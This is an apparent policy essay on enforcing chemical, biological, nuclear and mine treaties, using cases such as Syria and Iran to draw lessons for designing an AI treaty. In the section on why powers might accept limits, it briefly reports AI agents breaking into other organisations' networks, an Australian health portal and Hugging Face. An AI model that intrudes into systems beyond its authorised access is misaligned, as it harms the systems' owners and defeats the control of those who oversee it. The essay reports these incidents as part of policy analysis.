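The general rules for states come from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state answers for its soldiers and officials, even when they exceed their orders, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its control. It does not answer for a company that acts alone, but it is responsible for failing to pass the laws a treaty requires.

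Other states may respond to a breach with countermeasures, which suspend a duty they owe the offender. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023, after Russia stopped inspections under New START. Countermeasures must not involve force, and a state must not respond to a chemical attack with one of its own.

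Treaty officials answer to the member states, which may have mixed motives. In April 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed its first director-general, José Bustani, after the United States accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the CWC. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation.

### From a suspicion to the Security Council

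The CWC sets out what its members can do about a suspected breach:

1. One party asks another to explain something suspicious, and the other has 10 days to reply.
2. If the reply is unconvincing, inspectors investigate.
3. The Executive Council considers their findings and decides whether the state has broken the convention.
4. The council gives the state a deadline to put things right.
5. If the state misses the deadline, the conference of all members can restrict or suspend its rights.
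6. In especially grave cases, the conference or the council brings the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, such as trade bans and asset freezes, and can authorise force. A decision needs nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. States can also impose sanctions without the Council. Since 2018 the European Union has had a sanctions list of people and organisations linked to chemical weapons, but anyone on it can still do business in countries that have no such list.

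### Syria under the CWC

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, and the Security Council resolved to impose measures if Syria did not comply. Government forces continued to use chemical weapons. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed a sanctions resolution. Later that year, a joint UN and OPCW body blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia then vetoed the renewal of that body's mandate, as The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* recounts.

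The CWC's members got around the veto in June 2018 by creating an investigation team inside the OPCW. In April 2020 the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. Two involved sarin, and in the third a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine through a hospital roof. Together they affected at least 106 people. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than criminal courts require, so the finding could support action against Syria but was not enough by itself to convict a pilot.

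In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored these weapons, disclose any it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the conference's resulting decision, suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Abstentions do not count towards the required two-thirds, so the decision passed easily despite opposition from Russia and China.

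The suspension came four years after the attacks, and Syria lost little by it. It remained a member with all its duties and could still attend meetings. Opponents questioned the investigators' legitimacy, and the *Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) to the OPCW called their mandate illegal. The CWC does not explicitly give the OPCW the task of naming a culprit, so the objection was at least arguable. An AI treaty could avoid the dispute by giving its investigators that task in the main text.

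Syria began to cooperate only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites and records. OPCW (2026) reports that inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, but in May 2026 the organisation announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. On 9 July 2026 the council restored Syria's rights by consensus. According to AP (2026), Syria was the first member to lose its vote as a punishment.

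The 2021 decision made reinstatement conditional on Syria completing everything demanded in 2020, but 19 of the 26 outstanding issues were still open in late June 2026 (Fadel Abdulghany, Syrian Network for Human Rights, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). The conference had relaxed the condition in November 2025, letting the council take "any progress made" into account, and stated that this set no precedent. Rewarding a cooperative new government was sensible, but a future violator will probably cite the case anyway.

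Suspending Syria's voting rights did not change Assad's behaviour, and a similar penalty probably would not change the behaviour of any other government willing to gas its own people. An AI treaty could instead suspend a violator's access to shared models and other benefits. This would be a harsher penalty, but it would also harm the country's doctors and scientists, and it would hardly affect the United States or China, whose companies build the models.

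### Prosecuting the people responsible

The suspension did not put anyone on trial. Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, and in 2014 Russia and China had blocked an attempt to refer its war to the court. National courts were the main alternative. In November 2023 French judges issued arrest warrants over the chemical attacks of August 2013. FIDH, a human rights federation, names the four suspects as Assad, his brother Maher, a presidential adviser and a general from the government's scientific research centre.

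France's highest court annulled the warrant for Assad in July 2025 because he was still president when the judges issued it, and a serving head of state is immune from arrest by foreign courts (International Commission of Jurists' *One step forward and one step back in the pursuit of justice* (2025)). He had lost that immunity by the time of the ruling, and French magistrates issued a new warrant the same summer, according to *Assad targeted by new French arrest warrant*. Assad lives in Russia, so a trial in his presence is unlikely.

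### Iran's safeguards case

Iran shows what happens when a case reaches the Security Council and the permanent members disagree. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran for failing to meet its safeguards obligations. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Accounts of the finding behind the vote differ, and there may have been two findings. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'* dates it to June 2025 and links it to uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates it to June 2026 and links it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into bombed facilities.

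Iran's ambassador argued that American and Israeli strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". The phrase resembles the legal test for force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event prevents it from performing a duty. The argument is serious when applied to access to bombed buildings. But Iran has also failed to provide updated reports on its nuclear material, and it is harder to see why bombing would make all reporting impossible.

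Eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained (Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). On 27 October the Council voted on whether to hold a meeting about the referral. The count was again 11 to 2 with two abstentions, according to the Iranian newspaper Kayhan, but the motion passed because permanent members can veto action by the Council but not procedural decisions such as holding a meeting.

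In 2006 they had supported action against Iran. The board reported Iran to the Security Council that year, and the Council ordered it to halt some nuclear work and later imposed several rounds of sanctions.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a clause meant to stop a veto in the UN Security Council from blocking the return of sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025. Russia and China say the three countries had no right to do so, and treat the sanctions as ended (The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026)). An AI treaty could use a similar clause to restore suspended penalties automatically, but it would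 work only if major trading partners enforced the penalties.

The United States now wants a monitoring panel outside the UN. Eleven countries set a precedent when they formed their own team to monitor sanctions on North Korea, after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's panel in March 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but Russia and China are unlikely to accept its findings.

### Complaints under the BWC

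The BWC has no inspectors, so it leaves complaints to governments. Article V obliges parties to consult each other about problems, and they have agreed that any of them can call a formal meeting. Cuba requested the first, in 1997, after accusing the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft. The meeting ended without a clear finding. Article VI lets a party take a complaint to the Security Council and obliges all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

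In 2022 Russia became the first party to use both procedures in one case. It claimed that Ukrainian laboratories with American support were doing military biological work. Ukraine and the United States denied this and said the laboratories were part of a public health programme. The parties met in August and September but could not agree on whether the two governments had answered Russia's questions. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission of Council members to investigate.

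On 2 November only China joined Russia in voting for the proposal. Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal was seven votes short, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it. The UN's disarmament chief had told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

The Security Council's rejection of Russia's complaint seems reasonable, since Russia had presented little evidence. But the procedure provided no independent team to examine the laboratories, and an examination might have settled the matter. A well-founded complaint against a permanent member would meet the same obstacle. A biotechnology protocol should therefore let its own conference start an investigation by majority vote and leave only sanctions to the Security Council.

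### An unlawful attack that nobody intended

In all these cases, people made the decisions, even if investigators had trouble proving who they were. If an AI system contributes to an unlawful attack, responsibility may be hard to assign even when the facts are clear. Suppose the officer who approves a proposed target every 20 seconds accepts a wrong one, and the bomb kills a family.

The officer is the operator. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, directing an attack against civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intends to do so. Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge, and knowledge includes awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The officer believed the building was a military post, so carelessness alone would not make the attack a crime under the statute. The UN tribunal for the former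 Yugoslavia required less, because it treated reckless attacks on civilians as wilful. A national court that followed the tribunal might convict an officer who knew the program was unreliable and approved its proposals anyway.

The commander could be guilty of ordering the attack, but only with the same intent. The Rome Statute also punishes military commanders who should have known about their troops' crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But this rule applies only if someone under the commander committed a crime. Software cannot commit a crime, and the officer did not commit one if they lacked the necessary intent.

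Error rates make the commander's position more complicated. If each proposal has a 5% chance of being wrong and the officer catches none of the errors, the chance of getting through an hour's 180 approvals without a mistake is:

0.95¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.0001

A commander who has seen these figures is practically certain that some strikes will hit the wrong building. A prosecutor could argue that the commander therefore knows this will happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that every army knows some of its strikes will go wrong, and that the commander meant each strike to hit a military target. Courts have not settled which argument is right, and the answer might depend largely on the error rate.

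The developer is harder still to prosecute. An engineer who made an ordinary mistake did not intend an attack on civilians. To convict someone of assisting a crime under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor normally has to show that the person acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over companies. Victims' relatives could try to sue the company in a national court, but American military suppliers have strong defences against such claims, especially if the government approved the design.

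A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even without proof that anyone intended harm, but someone must still show that it broke a rule. If its forces took all feasible precautions, any deaths they caused may have been lawful. An officer can plead lack of time, but that excuse is much weaker for the state, because its army could have employed more officers or approved fewer strikes.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does, and that using one would therefore be wrong. Human Rights Watch has made a similar argument about gaps in criminal and civil liability. Critics of this argument reply that people still decide to build, buy and launch these weapons. They say a commander who launches a weapon whose effects she can't predict is already at fault, and the state must answer for the damage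 whatever she intended.

The law has also long held no one criminally responsible for some deadly mistakes in war. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. The attack killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and concluded that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

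Existing law therefore covers state responsibility fairly well on paper, but it leaves a gap in individual criminal responsibility that predates AI. AI can widen that gap by dividing a decision among many people, none of whom knows enough to be guilty. A warfare protocol could require each army to name a commander responsible for every targeting system and to send that person regular figures on mistaken strikes, so that the commander could not plead ignorance. Parties could also make it a crime under national law to field such a system recklessly, so that prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone wanted civilians to die.

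### Reaching companies through national law

Article VII of the CWC is a good model for the national laws that would apply an AI treaty to developers and laboratories. It requires each party to make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the convention forbids states to do. The law must also cover the party's citizens abroad. Each party must set up a national authority as its contact with the OPCW. In the United States, a violation can bring life imprisonment, or the death penalty if someone dies.

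The national law has to define its offences carefully. In 2014 the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist who had spread irritating chemicals on the door handle, car and mailbox of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The text of the US chemical weapons law seemed to cover this, but the court doubted that Congress had meant it to apply to a local assault. A law against "using AI to cause biological harm" might be worded too broadly in the same way.

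Prosecution also comes late, often after somebody has been hurt. A regulator that issues licences can act earlier, for example by suspending the influenza company's licence if it stopped checking its customers. An auditor could pick 50 customers at random each year and see whether the company had confirmed who they were and what they wanted. The regulator should choose the auditor, even if the company pays, because a company choosing its own could look for a more lenient one.

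To make audits possible, the company would have to keep its test results, its customers' identities and logs of their use of the model's riskiest functions. An investigation may begin years after the event, so a reasonable minimum would be the eight years that the American policy sets for records of DNA orders. The logs would contain customers' research secrets, so auditors should see them only under confidentiality rules.

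Penalties have to be large enough to deter violations. California's law on the largest AI developers allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which a big company could easily pay. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A treaty could set a minimum fine based on turnover, so that companies wouldn't move to the country with the lowest fines.

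Employees often know about a violation before any auditor does. California's law gives special protections to employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but only if their job involves assessing or managing such risks. A laboratory technician who notices a strange order may need the same protection.

National laws work badly when the government is the violator. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that his country had secretly developed a new group of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. The authorities arrested him for disclosing state secrets and dropped the case only in 1994. An AI treaty could let people report violations directly to its secretariat and forbid parties to punish them for it. A dictatorship would probably punish them anyway, but that would be a separate breach of the treaty.

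### Tracing an attack to its source

None of these penalties can follow until investigators establish who was responsible, which may take years for a biological attack. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI traced the spores to a flask in an American army laboratory and in 2008 identified a scientist there as the culprit, but he killed himself before he could be charged. A 2011 scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. International investigators would rarely have the full access to a country and its laboratories that the FBI had.

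The main international tool is the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the General Assembly set up in 1987 to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. Any UN member can report a suspected attack, and the Secretary-General can send a team without a Security Council vote. The team takes samples, examines victims and interviews witnesses. Its members come from a list of experts that governments nominate, and nominated laboratories analyse the samples.

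In August 2013 a team was already in Damascus when rockets hit the suburb of Ghouta. The team reached the area five days later and found "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin. It did not name a culprit because its mandate covered only whether someone had used chemical weapons.

Nobody has yet used the mechanism to investigate a biological attack. It has no standing team of inspectors, and it normally needs the consent of the state where the attack happened. It can investigate alleged use but not a secret laboratory. It also depends on a government making an allegation, and an outbreak may look natural for weeks. NTI has proposed a separate UN mechanism for outbreaks of unknown origin, which could start work before anyone made an accusation.

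AI would make it harder to identify who committed a violation. Investigators often trace a microbe by comparing its genome with samples in laboratory collections, but a genome designed by a biological AI model might have no close relative there. The genome also might not show which model produced it. If a drone attacks a hospital, investigators may recover its parts but find that the software has been erased, or that several armies use the same model.

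The most useful evidence might be in a company's logs, which could show that a customer had designed a similar sequence six months earlier. The Secretary-General's investigators cannot compel a company to hand them over. A treaty could require parties to preserve such records as soon as an investigation begins, and to release the relevant ones within days. This would not help if the attacker had run an open-weight model on a private computer. Investigators would then have to rely on DNA orders, equipment purchases and witnesses.

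Even a government with good evidence might hesitate to accuse another. In the essay collection by Bertherat and colleagues, Amanda Moodie Muldowney points out that attribution has harmful consequences for the victim and other states, as well as the violator. A victim might lose trade or provoke a further attack. An AI treaty could reduce the pressure on the victim by having its technical investigators publish who they believe was responsible, so that the victim did not have to make the accusation alone.

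## Joining, changing and leaving the treaty

Most disarmament talks run by consensus, so one state can block a text that all the others want by formally objecting. Often a hint of an objection is enough, because the chair will drop the disputed passage to save the rest. For example, Russia's objections weakened the CCW's new mandate on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

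Supporters of a blocked treaty can put it to a vote in the UN General Assembly. In August 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), a ban on all nuclear explosions, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The General Assembly also adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked it. But countries that lose the vote can still refuse to join, and India has still not signed the CTBT.

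Another way is to negotiate outside the usual forum. Canada began separate talks on landmines in October 1996, after the states party to the CCW had agreed only on modest limits. In the final round, in Oslo, states could make decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, failed to get them and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Convention, but Russia, China and India never joined. The convention still had a large effect. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the legal trade in mines almost stopped.

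Outvoting the nuclear powers on nuclear command and control would achieve very little. In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons with one vote against, but the treaty has not changed how any nuclear-armed state runs its forces. A protocol on launch decisions needs consensus, but only among the states that have nuclear weapons. Other governments would resent being excluded from the negotiations and could reasonably ask for a right to comment on the draft.

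Majority voting suits biotechnology better, because DNA screening does some good in each country that adopts it. If Iran or Russia refused the text, suppliers elsewhere would still check their customers. A refusal by the United States or China would weaken the rules much more, since both have large biotechnology industries and leading AI companies. The same reasoning applies to rules on chemistry models and chemical suppliers.

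Neither method works well for warfare. Under consensus, the states with the most advanced weapons can cut the text down to duties they already accept. A protocol adopted without those states would mostly bind armies that worry people less. The mine campaign shows that a treaty can shame states that stay outside it to some extent. But mines had limited military value and obvious civilian victims, whereas armies in Ukraine rely on drones every day. It seems sensible to let the CCW's experts finish their work in 2028 and move the talks elsewhere if the result is weak. The prospect of a separate treaty might make the objectors more flexible before then.

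The treaty's conference also needs a voting rule, and the CWC has a good one. Members try for consensus, wait 24 hours if they fail, and can then decide by a two-thirds vote. Without the option to vote, Syria's allies could have blocked its suspension.

### When a treaty takes effect

Negotiators also have to decide how many states, or which ones, must ratify before the rules bind anyone.

| Treaty | Main condition for entry into force | Time from opening for signature |
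|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Convention | Any 40 states | 1 year 3 months |
| NPT | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 others | 1 year 8 months |
| BWC | 22 states, including the same three | 2 years 11 months |
| CWC | Any 65 states | 4 years 3 months |
| CTBT | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations already check for explosions, but its inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

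A long list of names is risky even if every government on it is fairly willing. If each of the 44 states had a 98% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would do so is:

0.98⁴⁴ ≈ 0.41

In practice the decisions are not independent. Some governments wait for a rival to ratify first, which makes a deadlock more likely.

The Chemical Weapons Convention did not require any particular state to ratify it before it took effect, and this put pressure on the United States. By late 1996 enough states had ratified for the convention to take effect in April 1997, whether or not the United States joined. If it stayed out, the United States would have had no seat on the new Executive Council, and its companies would have faced limits on selling certain chemicals to members. The American chemical industry supported ratification, and the Senate approved it five days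 before the convention took effect.

A biotechnology protocol could use the same method. It might take effect after 30 ratifications, and its parties would then buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. A country with a large DNA industry would lose customers by staying out. Rules on chemistry models could work similarly.

The nuclear command protocol needs to name the states that must ratify it before it takes effect, because neither Russia nor the United States would accept limits that did not bind the other. Requiring all nine nuclear-armed states to ratify would give North Korea a veto. If each had a 90% chance of ratifying, which is generous, the chance that all nine would ratify is about 39%. Requiring only the United States, Russia and China would raise the chance of the protocol taking effect to about 73%, and the other six could join later.

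For warfare, a low threshold, such as the 20 states that a CCW protocol needs, would at least bring the rules into force. But Poland is unlikely to accept limits on its drones if Russia has none. The protocol could bind a state only towards others that accept the same rules, as the CCW does and as many states required when they joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925. This condition would weaken the commitment, but Russia's neighbours might not sign without it.

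### Why a leading power might accept limits

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. President Richard Nixon's advisers thought a country that already had nuclear weapons had little use for them, and feared that cheap biological weapons would mainly help weaker enemies. AI that can help design pathogens presents a similar choice. American and Chinese companies lead the field, but a terrorist with a copy of a capable model could use it against either country.

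Fear of a rival can also lead a government to favour limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper on how such agreements might end, puts the American lead over China in AI models at about seven months. A government with so short a lead might prefer rules that bind both sides over an advantage it could soon lose. A lead also doesn't prevent accidents. If an American agent accidentally entered a Chinese power company's network, as one did an Australian health portal, Beijing might take it for an attack.

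The same lead is also the main argument for refusing. Donald Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 set out plans to use AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". Hiebert also cites Georgetown University researchers who examined thousands of Chinese military purchase requests and found prototypes meant to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Neither military is likely to give up such systems in return for a promise it can't check.

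The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale after Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. American officials remember this and tend to expect China to cheat too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which is wrong, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A government that believes all the danger comes from the other side will see little reason to limit itself.

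These motives vary by field. A leading power loses little by screening DNA orders and gains some protection from terrorists. In nuclear command, it gains from its rival's restraint and already promises much restraint itself. The case for refusing is strongest in ordinary warfare, because the military advantage is large and cheating is hard to detect.

### American, Chinese and Russian positions

The American government opposes an international regulator for AI but has not ruled out all regulation. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States was against "any form of globalist regulation". After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports. Read together,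 the remarks leave room for small agreements with Beijing but almost none for a treaty body with powers over American companies.

China is friendlier to international rules in principle. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports a role for the United Nations and opposes technological monopolies and unilateral restrictions, partly as a complaint about American chip controls. In a joint statement with the Netherlands, China backed stronger multilateral governance of military AI, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. Xi said at the White House in September that AI should always be "under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China did not accept a specific binding limit in any of these statements, and would probably want access to chips and models in return for one.

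Russia has been the plainest of the three about military AI, and regards existing law as sufficient. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Russia would be unlikely to accept new limits on its weapons while it is fighting in Ukraine. It might have fewer objections to rules on civilian biology, but its disputes with the United States over laboratories would come up in those talks too.

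### The American and Chinese dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held a first exchange on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. China Central Television's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a separate channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both statements, which match closely except that the American version uses "SI" where the Chinese version uses "AI".

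Neither statement defines an incident. The Greek technology site InfoCom points out that the start date and the information each side would share are also unsettled. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

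Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a similar list of topics for the November round after speaking to people close to the Chinese negotiators. The list included a shared scale of risks, deadlines for notices and consequences for failing to send them. Bessent's public list was less demanding. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release.

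Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but according to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi spoke only of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If only the operation needed approval, a general could authorise a month of autonomous attacks in a single decision.

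The formal dialogue was separate, and both sides confirmed its next meeting for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. On 24 November, an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still carried a note that the meeting was due that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

The arrangement consists of parallel announcements rather than a treaty. Neither government has to report anything under it, and either could stop taking part without breaking a legal duty. Chan told The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

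An AI incident channel can be worth having even without a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. Both agreements came from leaders frightened by the crisis, though the hotline did not cause the ban. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. An AI incident channel therefore needs trained people at both ends who have orders to answer.

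### Changing the technical rules

A treaty on AI would contain numbers and lists that go out of date within a year or two. The CWC separates rules of this kind from its main obligations. To amend the convention itself, a majority of all parties must vote for the change with none against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Technical changes to the annexes, including the schedules of chemicals, follow a shorter procedure:

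1. A party proposes a change, and the OPCW's director-general evaluates it.
2. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the council supports the change, it passes unless a party objects within another 90 days.
4. If a party objects, the conference of all members decides.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after members receive notice of it.

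Nobody has to ratify anything. With no objections, the whole process takes about a year.

Members changed the schedules for the first time after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions that October, and Russia made its own proposal. The conference adopted versions of both by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020. The general-purpose criterion already made Novichoks illegal as weapons, but the change added duties to declare them and accept inspections.

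Those 20 months were tolerable for nerve agents, which the Soviet Union had developed decades earlier. They would be a problem for a threshold based on computing power. Suppose developers learn to reach the same dangerous capability with half as much computing each year. After 20 months, they would need only this fraction of the original amount:

0.5^(20/12) ≈ 0.31

A model with less than a third of the threshold's computing power could then be as dangerous as those the negotiators meant to cover, and its developer would not have to test it.

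The AI treaty should therefore work faster. Its scientific staff could propose a new threshold or test, which would take effect after 60 days unless a third of the parties objected. Governments will fear that officials might use this power to expand the treaty, so the annex should contain only details such as numerical thresholds, approved tests and the questions on declaration forms. Adding decision-support systems to a protocol that covered only autonomous weapons, for example, would be a political change and need a proper amendment.

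### Leaving the treaty

Most arms control treaties let a state leave. The NPT and the BWC allow it if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised the state's supreme interests, and require three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. The leaving state judges for itself whether the events are extraordinary.

North Korea's attempt to leave the NPT shows how much can go wrong. It gave notice in 1993 and suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed it had only one day left to wait. The parties have never agreed on whether it properly left.

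The recent departures from the Mine Ban Convention were more orderly, with each country giving the required six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and would need to buy or make new ones.

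Ukraine could not leave in this way, because a state at war when its notice period expires remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead. The text doesn't provide for suspension, and several parties objected.

The wartime rule stops a state from dropping a humanitarian promise just when the promise matters, but it may also push a frightened government to leave while it is still at peace. A warfare protocol would face the same problem, especially if Russia stayed outside it. Limits that leave a weapon useful, such as a cap on the area a radar-hunting drone may search, would probably survive a crisis better than a total ban.

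A notice period also protects less when the weapon is software, because an army could reinstall a forbidden program on the day its withdrawal took effect, whereas Finland needed time to rebuild its stock of mines. The AI treaty should therefore require a state that leaves to keep guarding any model weights and inspection secrets it received as a party, and should end its access to shared models when it gives notice. A total ban on AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons should not allow withdrawal, though the BWC and the CWC both do. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal allows none unless the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

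### Review and expiry

Some treaties expire unless their members renew them. The NPT began with a term of 25 years, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. New START had a ten-year term that could be extended by at most five years. Finke compares such clauses for an agreement that would cap the computing power used to train AI models, and finds that none of the treaties compared specifies when its purpose has been achieved. They mostly deal with states that want to leave before then.

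A cap on AI needs conditions for relaxing it, because keeping it too long would deny people the benefits of better models. Finke wants these conditions to reflect the real level of risk and to be easy to check, but these aims conflict. A five-year limit is easy to check, but the passage of time doesn't make AI safe, and companies could spend the fifth year preparing a burst of development. An absence of incidents is also fairly easy to observe, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. Progress in safety research is a better measure of risk, but experts would keep arguing about how much is enough.

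Finke recommends a five-year agreement with the cap in force from the first day. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

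Most of the weapons treaty, by contrast, should never expire. The ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons will still be needed when the software improves, and so will the duty to screen DNA orders, although the screening method will change. But an expiry date makes sense for restrictions that only substitute for missing defences. For example, the rule against publishing the weights of dangerous biological models could lapse after five years unless a two-thirds majority renewed it. Before that vote, the treaty's scientists would report how many suppliers screened their orders and how many dangerous sequences those suppliers caught in tests. If suppliers caught nearly all of them, the parties could allow more open models; otherwise, supporters of the rule would have strong evidence for renewing it.
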